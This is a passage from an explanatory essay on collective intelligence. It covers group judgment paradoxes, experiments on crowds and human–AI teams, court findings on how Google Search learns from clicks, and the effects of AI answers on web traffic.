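If each channel delays the 10-day job by 0.02 days, or about ten minutes, then eight people take 2 + 1 + 0.56 = 3.56 days. Sixteen take 4.9 days. Thirty take almost 11 days, longer than one person would take alone.

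Companies avoid most of these channels by giving each person one boss, so a hierarchy of 100 people needs only 99 reporting lines. This can make a company quicker, but it can also make its judgment worse, because reports pass through more filters on their way up, as in Beer's account of management, and the people at the top gain influence over what everyone else believes.

### The discursive dilemma

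So far the question has been whether a group finds the correct answer. The goal claim requires that a group can have aims that are not simply those of its members. The best-known argument for a related idea, that a group can hold judgments its members do not, comes from a puzzle about judges.

Three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

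| | Was the contract valid? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The defendant wins if the court votes on the conclusion, but loses if it votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from them.

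The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that, in cases like this one, no voting rule can always produce complete and consistent judgments if it allows the judges to hold any consistent opinions, gives each judge equal weight and treats every question the same way.

Suppose liability also requires a third premise, that the breach caused a loss, and each judge rejects a different one of the three. Every premise passes by two votes to one, so a court that votes on premises finds the defendant liable, even though all three judges believe that the defendant is not liable.

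In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue from such cases that a group's judgments are not a simple function of its members' judgments on the same question. They add that a group must stay consistent over time to act at all. Suppose the three directors of a bakery company vote in January to build a new bakery and in March not to borrow. In June they consider whether to pay the usual dividend, but the company can't afford all three policies. Each director supports two policies and rejects a different third, so each policy has a majority. If the board keeps to its earlier decisions, it has to cut the dividend against the wishes of two directors. List and Pettit hold that a group which forms judgments and aims in this way, keeps them consistent and acts on them is an agent in its own right, although it has no mind apart from its members and their organisation.

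Critics of group agency answer that the members' votes and the rule for combining them fully determine the result. A spreadsheet could combine the votes in the same way, and nobody would say it has beliefs. On this view, "the court holds the defendant liable" is a convenient description of three people who have agreed to act on the outcome of a procedure. List and Pettit accept that the members' attitudes and the way they are organised determine what the group does, but reply that an observer can often predict a company better from its stated policies and past decisions than from the opinions of individual directors, much as one can predict a person without tracing every neuron.

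Much of this disagreement depends on how strictly one defines "agent". The table shows that a group can reach a conclusion that most of its members reject, and the version with three premises shows that it can reach one that they all reject. But a group can reach a verdict without having a goal. The judges may be content with the verdict because they value the procedure, and they could change the procedure if they were not.

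Critics also point out that members can vote strategically. In the case with two premises, Judge B thinks that the contract was valid but that the defendant did not break it. If the court votes on premises, Judge B can foresee that the defendant will lose. By voting that the contract was invalid, Judge B can reverse the majority on that premise and win the case for the defendant. The court would then officially find the contract invalid because one judge wanted the defendant to win.

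## Experiments on groups of people and machines

Real groups never quite meet the assumptions of these theorems, so only experiments can show how well such groups perform. Researchers have run many, first on people alone and more recently on people working with AI.

### Are some groups good at everything?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency as general intelligence. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, asked whether groups have a similar general intelligence. In the first of their two studies, 40 groups of three worked on a set of tasks for up to five hours. In the second, 152 groups of two to five people worked on puzzles, negotiations, moral decisions and brainstorming.

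They then used factor analysis, which finds the single score per group that accounts for the most variation across all the tasks. This score, the "c factor", accounted for about 43% of the variation. With five unrelated tasks, it would account for 20%, plus a little by chance. A correlation of about 0.3 between every pair of tasks would produce 43%.

The c factor also predicted how well groups did on a further task. Its correlation with performance was 0.52 for computer draughts in the first study and 0.28 for architectural design in the second, so it accounted for 27% and 8% of the variation. The correlation for members' average intelligence was only 0.18 in each study. Groups scored higher when their members took more equal turns speaking and were better at judging emotions from photographs of eyes.

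Other researchers had trouble finding the c factor. Credé and Howardson reanalysed six samples and concluded that the data did not support a general factor of much importance, according to *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021). Bates and Gupta ran their own experiments and attributed around 80% of the differences between groups to the members' average IQ, according to *High-performing teams*. Rowe and colleagues found 19 samples, seven of them from researchers outside Woolley's circle. All the independent attempts to reproduce the c factor failed at least partly, while every attempt that involved Woolley or her co-authors succeeded. Rowe and colleagues also judged about 80% of the studies too small to detect the main correlations reliably.

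*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor of collective intelligence. How members worked together predicted this factor better than their individual skill did. The larger sample resolves the complaint about small studies, but the complaint about independence remains because Woolley also co-wrote this paper.

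*Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* found that the eyes test predicted the scores of groups who communicated only by text, so the test may measure something broader than reading faces. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* notes that many people score near the top of the test, which makes it poor at telling them apart.

Even if the c factor is real, it only measures how well groups perform relative to other groups. Ten committees could rank in the same order on every task while each did worse than its best member would have done alone. The c factor may help an employer put together a good team, but testing whether a group outperforms its best member requires comparing the two directly.

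### Guessing while others watch

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested whether a crowd's estimates get worse when people see one another's answers. They divided 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12, seated them in separate cubicles, and asked six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average on two of the questions, everyone's individual answers on another two, and nothing on the remaining two.

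The accuracy of the students' combined first answers depended greatly on the method of averaging. Students often got the order of magnitude wrong, and a few enormous guesses pulled the ordinary average far too high. Switzerland had 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, but the average guess was 2,644. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses and so reduces the effect of the largest, was 132. The ordinary average was closer to the truth than an individual's first guess in only 21.3% of cases. On the logarithmic scale, the average was closer in 77.1%.

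Students who saw other people's answers moved their own answers closer to them. The group's error hardly changed, but the truth ended up nearer the edge of the range of answers, and the students became more confident.

This is partly because the members' average squared error always equals the squared error of the group's average plus the variance of the guesses. For the five people guessing the 1,000 beans in a jar, that is 82,000 = 400 + 81,600. Suppose they all see their average of 1,020 and move halfway towards it. The variance falls to a quarter, or 20,400, so the members' average squared error falls to 20,800. The squared error of the group's average is still 400. An outsider who sees the guesses bunched between 810 and 1,210 may well trust them more, although their average is no more accurate.

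"Undermine" is rather a strong word for what happened in Zurich, because the groups did not become less accurate. Their error even fell slightly when they saw the average, since the average was too high and most of their own guesses were too low. The harm was their false confidence. Lorenz and colleagues also found weaker effects on easier questions.

Social influence can even make a group's estimates more accurate. Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?* describes an online experiment by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania that asked people to estimate quantities such as the calories in food. Group estimates improved in decentralised networks and got worse in centralised ones, much as one would expect from Golub and Jackson's model of influence.

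### The same songs in parallel worlds

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an experiment in which 14,341 people listened to unknown songs on a website and downloaded the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the songs. The others belonged to one of eight "worlds" and could also see how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. All the worlds had the same 48 songs and began with no downloads, so a song's quality could not explain why it did well in one world and badly in another.

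Making the download counts more prominent increased the gap between hits and failures and made hits harder to predict. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere in the rankings. Watts later described a song that ranked 26th among listeners who saw no counts, but first in one world and 40th in another.

In a sequel, *Leading the Herd Astray*, the experimenters reversed the popularity ranking of songs for some of the 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real, though the very best songs eventually recovered.

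The experiment reproduces the feedback loop of a search engine that ranks pages by clicks, but with a control group, which a real search engine lacks. The people in each world influenced one another through the counter, and this made them worse at finding good songs. The stakes were low, since a bad choice wasted only a few minutes, and people might look harder before buying a car. But the stakes are just as low for much of what people choose on a social network.

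### Bots that sometimes act at random

A machine can also help a group to coordinate. In 2017 Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis tested this with 4,000 people in 230 networks of 20 positions. Each player had to pick a colour different from those of all neighbouring players, and could see only those neighbours. Bots (simple automatic players) held three positions in most of the networks.

The bots helped most when they had many neighbours and chose a colour at random about 10% of the time. They cut the median time to a solution by 55.6% compared with networks of people alone.

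A random choice can help players who are stuck. Suppose four players in a line, each choosing between two colours, have picked red, blue, blue, red. The second and third players clash, but neither gains by switching, because each would then clash with the player on the other side. If everyone made only sensible moves, they would stay stuck. But if the fourth player switches to blue at random, the third player clashes with both neighbours and changes to red. The line is then red, blue, red, blue, with no clashes.

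The bots also helped people who were not their neighbours, because people began to play differently with one another too. This is good evidence for the coupling claim, but weaker evidence that people and machines should work together on such a task, since a computer that could see the whole network would colour its 20 positions almost instantly.

People's beliefs about a machine can matter as much as its behaviour. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes an experiment on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but this advantage disappeared once the partners learned they were playing with a bot.

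### Two tests for people working with AI

Suppose a clerk catches 70% of false invoices, a program catches 85%, and the clerk using the program catches 80%. The program helps the clerk, but the company would catch more false invoices by using the program alone.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes human augmentation, in which the combination performs better than the person alone, from human–AI synergy, in which it performs better than both the person alone and the AI alone. People often report augmentation as if it were synergy.

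Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of them on older kinds of AI that classify or predict. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of people alone and AI alone.

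One set of experiments in their sample, by Cabrera and colleagues, shows both outcomes. People made the final decision with advice from a program that was right 73% of the time. When they had to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the program, so they would have done better to always accept its answer. When they classified pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the program.

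The person improves on the program here only by overruling it when it is wrong. Suppose the question has two possible answers and the person and the program make independent errors. In the hotel task, the person would be right and the program wrong in 0.55 × 0.27, or about 15%, of cases. The program would be right and the person wrong in 0.45 × 0.73, or about 33%. The person would therefore be right in only 31% of the cases where the two disagree. The same calculation for the bird task gives 61%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine, and their wider results fit this. Compared with the better of the two working alone, combinations showed an average gain of 0.46 when the person was better and an average loss of 0.54 when the AI was.

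The type of task also mattered. Combinations lost 0.27 on decisions, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, and gained 0.19 on tasks such as writing text or making images, though the gain rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance. A plausible reason for the difference is that somebody writing a report can supply the idea and leave the routine paragraphs to the program, while in most of the decision experiments the person and the program each did the whole job and the person then chose between their answers. Only three of the experiments divided the task between the person and the program in advance.

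### What newer models have changed

Nearly all of that evidence predates the widespread use of generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI only, with 1,955 results from 420 papers.

| Average difference in performance (Hedges' *g*) | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
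| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| 95% confidence interval for the second comparison | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

The pattern has held even though the technology has changed completely. The shortfall looks larger than before, but the two intervals overlap widely, and the shortfall shrinks to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. Fewer than one in eleven of the newer results come from experiments that also measured the AI alone, so the rest cannot be used to assess synergy.

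Part of the shortfall may come from the method. If two equally good performers take a test, the one with the higher score has probably been a little lucky, so "the better of the two" is a slightly too high standard. With 50 people in each condition and no real difference between the conditions, this luck would account for a shortfall of about 0.08, which is too little to explain an average of −0.35.

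Generative AI helped people most on tasks where it was stronger than they were, mainly decisions. People and AI were more evenly matched at creating things. Dividing the work between them was associated with better results on both tests, a link the 2024 analysis had too few experiments to establish. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as ideas to test in new experiments, because they made many comparisons and the studies differed in other ways.

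They also let AI agents do most of the work, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. An agent built on another company's model checked 30 papers at each stage and agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. The researchers themselves checked 30 papers per stage, which they call a sanity check. They accepted only peer-reviewed papers, so the models in those papers must lag behind the ones on sale in late 2026.

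A stronger model makes the first test easier to pass and the second harder. If the model is right 95% of the time and the person 75%, then under the same assumptions as before, the person has only a 14% chance of being right when the two disagree. An overseer like this should overrule the model only with a specific reason to think it is wrong, such as knowing a fact the model lacks.

People might learn to recognise such cases if told how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that most had overlooked this kind of feedback. Studies that gave it to participants showed somewhat higher synergy. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when participants also got feedback, and with losses when they did not. A cyberneticist would expect these results,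 though they come only from comparisons between studies.

### New products and advertisements

The experiments closest to office work mostly apply only the first test. For *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spend a day developing ideas for new products. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs of one technical and one commercial specialist, with or without a GPT-4 model.

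Judges rated ideas from pairs without AI 0.24 standard deviations higher than ideas from people working alone without AI. Compared with the same baseline, ideas from individuals with AI scored 0.37 higher and those from pairs with AI scored 0.39 higher. One person with AI thus did at least as well as two people without it, and adding a second person barely improved the average once the first had AI. However, pairs with AI produced the largest share of the very best ideas, which matters to a company that will develop only one idea in a hundred.

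The experiment had no condition in which the model worked alone, so it does not show how much of the 0.37 came from the person.

Harang Ju and Sinan Aral (2025) tested whether an AI agent can take a colleague's place. They assigned more than 2,200 people to work with either another person or an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank. People paired with an agent made at least 50% more advertisements each than people paired with another person. Because the agent is not counted as a worker, a 50% gain per worker means that a person with an agent made 1.5 advertisements for every 2 made by a pair of people.

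The agents helped with the text, but pairs of people made better images. Ju and Aral ran the advertisements on the social network X, where they appeared about five million times. Those made by a person and an agent performed about as well overall as those made by two people. A firm could presumably save on wages by pairing people with agents, but its advertisements would not improve unless it learned to use the agent for the text and a person for the images.

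### Two ways to combine a doctor and a model

In medical diagnosis, the result has depended on how researchers combined the doctor and the model. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers wrote, scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so it also outscored the doctors who used it.

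Nikolas Zöller and colleagues (2025) took more than 2,000 written cases for which doctors had already listed their diagnoses, collected lists from five language models, and merged the lists by a fixed rule. The doctors and models did not interact. Groups that mixed doctors and models were more accurate than single doctors, single models, groups of doctors and groups of models. The mixed groups did better because doctors and models made different kinds of errors. When the models missed the right diagnosis, doctors often had it on their lists.

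This fits the mathematical argument for counting a model as one more voter. The doctors in the earlier trial had to decide how much weight to give the model's opinion, and most people are bad at that. The two studies used different cases and models, so comparing them gives only weak evidence, and a written case is much simpler than a real patient. A hospital using the second method would also have to pay for several opinions on each case.

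### Better work that is more alike

An AI model that improves each person's work can still reduce the variety of what a group produces. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write very short stories, and offered some of them one or several opening ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with its help as more novel and better written, and the least creative writers gained the most. But these stories were also more alike than those written without it. The advertisements in Ju and Aral's experiment were also more alike when people had worked with agents.

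A magazine with room for one story gains from this, but the editor of an anthology may lose. The danger for a group that has to judge something is that its members' errors become more correlated.

The Procter & Gamble experiment suggests that some sameness is welcome. Without AI, technical specialists mostly proposed technical ideas and commercial specialists mostly proposed commercial ones. With AI, both made broader, more balanced proposals, so the two departments differed less. This should help a manager who wants one sound proposal, but managers may lose what they used to learn from the departments' disagreements.

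In each of these experiments, all the participants used the same model in much the same way. Different models or instructions might restore some of the variety.

### From an afternoon's task to a firm

Most of these experiments lasted a day or less, and in some cases a longer trial would have reversed the result. Bastani and colleagues (2025) let nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Turkey practise mathematics with GPT-4. Their practice scores rose by 48%, but in a later exam without GPT-4 they did 17% worse than pupils who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. A firm whose junior staff rely on AI in the same way could look more productive for years before it ran short of people able to check the work.

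Machines can also change how people treat one another. Shirado and colleagues (2023) had pairs of people remotely drive small robotic vehicles towards each other on a narrow road. Drivers without automatic steering learned to take turns giving way, but those with it never did, even after the experimenters switched it off. Testing only how well each driver avoided collisions would not have revealed this difference.

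In other respects, firms may do better than the experiments suggest. Vaccaro and colleagues had to leave out tasks that a person or an AI cannot do alone, because they would have had no solo result to compare with the joint one. Much of a large company's work consists of such tasks. A manager can also learn over several years which analyst to trust about prices and which about people, while strangers who meet for an afternoon have no time to find out who is good at what.

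The experiments also give no evidence for or against the claim about goals, because the researchers chose the task and the measure of success in each one. The owners of a commercial platform choose both and can change them after seeing what users do. In the music market experiment, the download counter followed one fixed rule throughout, and nobody at the website was paid to increase downloads.

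## What court records show about how Google learns from its users

When Musk said that people were "collectively programming the AI" in Google Search, outsiders knew little about what Google did with users' clicks. Much more became public through an antitrust case that the US Department of Justice and a group of states began in 2020. Google's engineers had to explain under oath how the ranking works. Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia published many of the details in his *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), which held that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, and his *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on remedies.

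### Links as votes

Google's best-known early method, PageRank, relied on many people as writers of web pages rather than as searchers. It treats a link from one page to another as a vote for the second page. A vote from a high-scoring page counts for more, and a page that links to several others divides its vote among them.

On a web of *N* pages, the score of page *p* is

PR(*p*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × (sum of PR(*q*)/L(*q*) over every page *q* that links to *p*)

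Here L(*q*) is the number of links on page *q*, and *d* is a "damping factor", usually 0.85. A page's score is the share of time a person would spend on it in the long run if they followed a random link 85% of the time and jumped to a random page the other 15%.

Suppose there are three pages. A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. Each page starts with 0.15/3 = 0.05, so

- A = 0.05 + 0.85 × C
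- B = 0.05 + 0.85 × A/2
- C = 0.05 + 0.85 × (A/2 + B)

The solution is about 0.39 for A, 0.21 for B and 0.40 for C. A and B each have one incoming link, but A scores nearly twice as high because it receives C's whole vote, while B receives half of A's. If the pages were people who listened to those they linked to, these scores would be their influence on the final consensus in Golub and Jackson's model.

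Some people add links to change a search engine's results, though most don't. In 2003 bloggers began linking the words "miserable failure" to the official biography of President George W. Bush, and the biography became Google's top result for the phrase. The bloggers were collectively programming Google in a fairly literal sense. The trick stopped working in 2007, when Google changed its algorithm.

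PageRank is now one of many inputs. A Google document in the 2025 opinion describes it as a measure of a page's distance "from a known good source", which feeds into a broader quality score.

### One search, step by step

Suppose someone types "bakry open sunday" into Google. Google has already copied and indexed a large part of the web, and its engineers used earlier searches to help decide which pages to copy and how often. It corrects the spelling, which it learned to do partly from people who mistyped a word and then tried again. It then scores the pages that might be relevant and displays them in order.

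According to the 2024 opinion, Google's click data include which results people choose, whether and how quickly they come back, how long they hover over a result, and how they scroll. Google might record, for example, that a person clicked the second result, came back after five seconds, then clicked the fourth and stayed there.

A system called Navboost adds up these records. Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, called it "just a giant table". It matches queries with the pages people clicked after entering them. Another system, Glue, extends the table to the rest of the results page, such as maps and images, and includes the searcher's location and type of device. If many people come straight back from the second bakery page and stay on the fourth, Google has a reason to move the fourth one up.

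A table of past clicks doesn't help with a query that nobody has typed before. For such queries, Google has RankEmbed, a machine-learning model that can match a query to a page with a similar meaning even if the page lacks some of the words. Engineers train it on part of 70 days of search logs and on scores from people Google pays to rate results. A user's click can therefore affect later results for a differently worded query.

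This is good evidence for the coupling claim, since clicks change the ranking and the ranking changes what people click. Google's staff saw it in much the same way. In one internal document, they attributed "Google's magic" to a "two-way dialogue with users" and wrote that most of the knowledge behind Google came from its users' minds. In another, they described what Google gets back from each search as "crystal-clear user feedback". That overstates how clear the feedback is, because a page may get clicks just because it is listed first.

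### How much the clicks are worth

Google trains Navboost on 13 months of user data. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, would need more than 17 years to collect as much.

The advantage is greatest for rare queries. An expert for the plaintiffs examined 3.7 million different phrases people typed into the two search engines in one week. Of these, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. Both companies have many clicks for a query like "weather", but Bing may never have received one about a bakery in a particular suburb. According to a Google document, rare queries made up about a third of all searches and 90% of all distinct ones.

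Mehta described a "flywheel" in which good results attract users, whose clicks then improve the results. But he also cited an economic study in which Allcott and colleagues estimated that access to Google's data on rare queries would raise Bing's click-through rate, the share of users who click on a link, from 23.5% to 24.8%. They estimated that Bing's market share would change by only about one percent.

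Mehta objected that the study covered only desktop computers, where Bing already does fairly well. On mobile devices, where Bing handles 1.3% of searches, the gain might be larger. The objection is reasonable, but if clicks were the main reason for Google's quality, one would expect a bigger improvement even on desktops. Some of Google's lead presumably comes from its engineers, its much larger index, and people's habits.

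Users also had less choice about whose AI they were "programming" than Musk's remark suggests. About half of all US searches went through browsers and phones covered by Google's distribution contracts, for which it paid more than $26 billion in 2021. Bing is the default in Microsoft's browser, Edge, and has about 80% of searches there, so many people apparently train whichever search engine came with their device.

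### Where clicks play a smaller part

Google's products differ greatly in how much they depend on searchers.

| Part of Google | Main ingredients | Role of searchers' clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Navboost and Glue | Records of searches and what people did next | Central |
| RankEmbed | Search logs and paid raters' scores | Important, but in much smaller amounts |
| Knowledge Graph, a database of facts | Data feeds, web pages and staff work | Minor |
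| Gemini base models | Text, mostly from the web | None in pre-training |

RankEmbed gave better results than earlier ranking models with a hundredth of the training data. Better methods can therefore replace a lot of click data, but the newer models still need fresh data, and Google kept Navboost alongside them. Lehman expected user data to matter less but still have a role.

The Knowledge Graph holds about five billion people, places and things, with 500 billion connections between them. A Google executive testified that click-and-query data did not play a "particularly meaningful" part in building it. Thousands of employees and contractors help to process the information. Some of the facts come from the public. For example, the owner of the bakery in Leeds may have sent Google its Sunday opening hours, which is a deliberate contribution, unlike a click.

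Gemini is Google's family of large language models. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, a model learns from a vast amount of text. Google considered adding click-and-query data at this stage but decided that the benefit would not justify the cost. The person who searched for the bakery thus taught the base model nothing by clicking, while someone who once wrote a blog post about it may have taught it a little. (Some writers describe large models as compressed human culture for this reason.)

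Google may still use clicks at a later stage. It used what a witness called "Search data" to adapt a Gemini model for AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, but the plaintiffs never established what kind of data this was or how much it mattered. Google's practice may also have changed since. Search Engine Roundtable's *Daily Search Forum Recap* (2026) reported on 1 December that Google had added a setting to the search history controls that lets people opt out of having their saved media used to train generative AI.

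A trial is good at establishing what a company does, but much worse at establishing how much it matters. Google's engineers testified under cross-examination, and lawyers could confront them with documents their colleagues had written years earlier for other purposes. But Google had a reason to play down the value of click data, and the rivals who testified hoped to receive it. When the plaintiffs failed to prove a point, Mehta often made no finding either way. For instance, he declined to make Google share its popularity score because he could not tell how far the score depended on user data. His decision is not evidence that the score makes little use of such data.

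### Who decides what a click means

Suppose page X gets 100 clicks, but 60 of those people return to the results within ten seconds. Page Y gets 70 clicks and 10 quick returns. If engineers count all clicks, X leads by 100 to 70. If they leave out clicks followed by a quick return, Y leads by 60 to 40. The engineers' choice of which clicks to count therefore determines which page comes first, even though the users' behavior is the same.

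Google's engineers decide which signals to use and how much weight each gets, and they write the instructions for the paid raters. Pandu Nayak, Google's vice president of search, testified that the company had not "turned over our ranking" to its deep-learning systems, and that it kept older signals partly because its engineers could understand them.

The same division is starker in advertising. Advertisers bid in an auction for places beside the search results, so their bids affect prices. But Google's staff could also adjust the auction with what they called "pricing knobs". Mehta found that Google had used these to raise prices, often by 5% to 15% at a time, and sometimes to meet revenue targets. Advertisers noticed they were paying more but did not realise Google was responsible.

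This gives only limited support to the goal claim. The system pursued an aim that neither searchers nor advertisers would have chosen, but Google's managers chose it and its shareholders presumably liked it.

Google's users are more accurately described as collectively supplying examples than as programming the system. A defender of Musk could reply that machine learning has changed what programming means, because engineers now give a model examples instead of writing a rule for every query, and users supply far more examples than Google's staff could. The users' behaviour does determine much of the system's information about bakeries in Leeds. However, people who answer a survey also determine its results, and nobody would say that they designed it. The same description fits the users of social networks, whose engineers rank posts by predicted engagement.

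### The order to share the data

Mehta ordered Google to give "qualified competitors" the click-and-query data behind Glue and RankEmbed at least twice, and a single snapshot of basic information about the pages in its index. Google would keep its models, its ranking signals and the Knowledge Graph. It would also have to license some of its search results to these competitors while they built their own systems. They could use these results for at most 40% of their queries in the first year, and for fewer later (Sharma, 2026, *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*).

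The court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on the final judgment, issued in December, settled who could qualify. Makers of AI chatbots are eligible, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Every recipient must show each year that it still plans to compete.

If competitors received the clicks without Google's engineers, the order would be an unusually direct test of what the clicks are worth. Privacy makes this difficult because a search for a rare illness from a small town may identify the person who typed it, even without a name. One safeguard, *k*-anonymity, is to release a record only if at least *k* people share it, so with *k* = 50, a query from three people would be withheld. But competitors most need these rare queries. When Google released search data under an earlier European requirement, its privacy filters removed 99% of queries, according to an expert's testimony. A similar filter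 in the United States could make users' contributions look almost worthless because it would remove the most useful ones.

The order took effect on 3 February 2026, but by late May Google had not had to hand over any data, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). The technical committee helping to carry out the order had not yet settled the licence terms or the privacy safeguards. Google asked Mehta to suspend the data sharing during its appeal. Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case* reports that he refused for the time being because sharing was still months away, and that he required 45 days' notice before it begins.

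At a hearing on 30 October, the judge was still worried about how long the preparations were taking (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*). In November, the committee told him that Google could supply search results to AI companies while blocking "grounding", the practice of basing a chatbot's answers on pages it has retrieved (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*).

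Google wants the appeals court to overturn the whole ruling, or at least to exclude AI companies from the data sharing. The states want the court to also ban Google from paying to be the default search engine (Dreid, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The court will hear arguments in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

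The European Commission may be the first to make Google share its search data. In July 2026 it specified which query, click, view and ranking data Google must share with other search engines and with AI services that include search. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) describes Google's appeal and its request for interim relief. Cybernews' *Google challenges EU search data order for AI rivals* reports that sharing should start by January 2027 if the decision stands.

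### When an answer replaces the click

Clicks may be a smaller part of how people search by the time anyone shares these data. Google introduced AI Overviews in 2024, and people who read these summaries may not need to visit a website.

The Pew Research Center (2025) examined the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary and on 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on only 1% of visits to pages that had one. Google disputed the study's methods. The comparison probably overstates the effect of the summaries, because they appear more often for questions that a sentence or two can answer.

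AI Overviews did not seem to hurt Google's own business. Mehta (2025), in *United States v. Google LLC*, found that US searches on Google had risen by 1.5% to 2% since the company introduced them. Websites could still have received fewer visitors. In Pew's data, about 18% of searches produced an AI summary. If the summaries caused the entire difference in clicks, 100 searches would lead to about 13.7 clicks on ordinary results instead of 15, a fall of 8%. Two per cent more searches would offset less than a quarter of that loss.

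Other measurements also suggest that AI answers reduce visits to websites. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human visits to Wikipedia had fallen by roughly 8% in a year, and attributed this partly to AI answers and partly to people looking for information on social media. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) compared English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in languages for which Google had not yet introduced AI Overviews. They estimated that the summaries reduced daily traffic to the English articles by about 15%. This is better evidence than a simple comparison over time, although other changes that affected only English readers could distort the estimate. Website owners should soon be able to check for themselves, since Search Engine Roundtable reported in December 2026 that Google had begun to give them click figures for its AI answers.

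Fewer clicks also weaken the feedback Google receives. When someone reads a summary and leaves, the log contains no click to show whether the answer was right. The person may be satisfied, may have given up, or may believe something false. Google can look for other signs, such as a second search on the same subject, but a person who trusts a wrong answer has no reason to search again.

AI answers may also lead people to write less online. Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% relative to these sites. The posts that disappeared were not noticeably worse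 than the rest.

By the end of 2025, people were asking only a few thousand new questions a month on Stack Overflow, down from about 200,000 at its peak in 2014. ChatGPT can't be responsible for all of the decline, which began years before its release. The effect also depends on the community. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) found a similar fall on Stack Overflow but none in programming groups on Reddit, a discussion site, and suggested that stronger social ties kept people there.

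Lyu and colleagues (2025) compared Wikipedia articles that resembled ChatGPT's answers on the same subjects with articles that did not. Among popular new articles, views and edits both fell more for the ones that ChatGPT could most easily replace. This matters for Wikipedia's future because it recruits its editors from its readers.

Asking a chatbot often makes sense for an individual programmer, since the answer comes in seconds and without rudeness. But an answer on Stack Overflow remains available to other programmers and for training later models. If a programmer and a chatbot solve a new problem in a private conversation, the chatbot's company may learn from it, while other programmers have to solve the problem again or ask the same chatbot.

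## Field experiments on social network feeds

The Google trial revealed a lot about how a platform learns from its users, but less about how it changes them. To test a social network's effect on its users, researchers can alter the feed (the list of posts people see when they open the app) for some users at random and compare them with the rest.

### How a feed ranks posts

Facebook and Twitter originally put the newest posts first. Most people don't have time to see everything shared by the accounts they follow, according to testimony published by MIT (2021), so platforms now choose which posts to show first. Managers turn their goals into metrics, such as how often people log in or how much advertisements earn. They may combine these metrics into a single score, or maximise one while checking that the others don't suffer much.

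A typical ranking program then works in three steps.

1. It predicts how likely this user is to like, reply to or share each post.
2. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results.
3. It sorts the posts by their totals.

Suppose post A is a friend's photo of a loaf of bread, and post B is a stranger's claim that only snobs bake at home. A like has a weight of 1.

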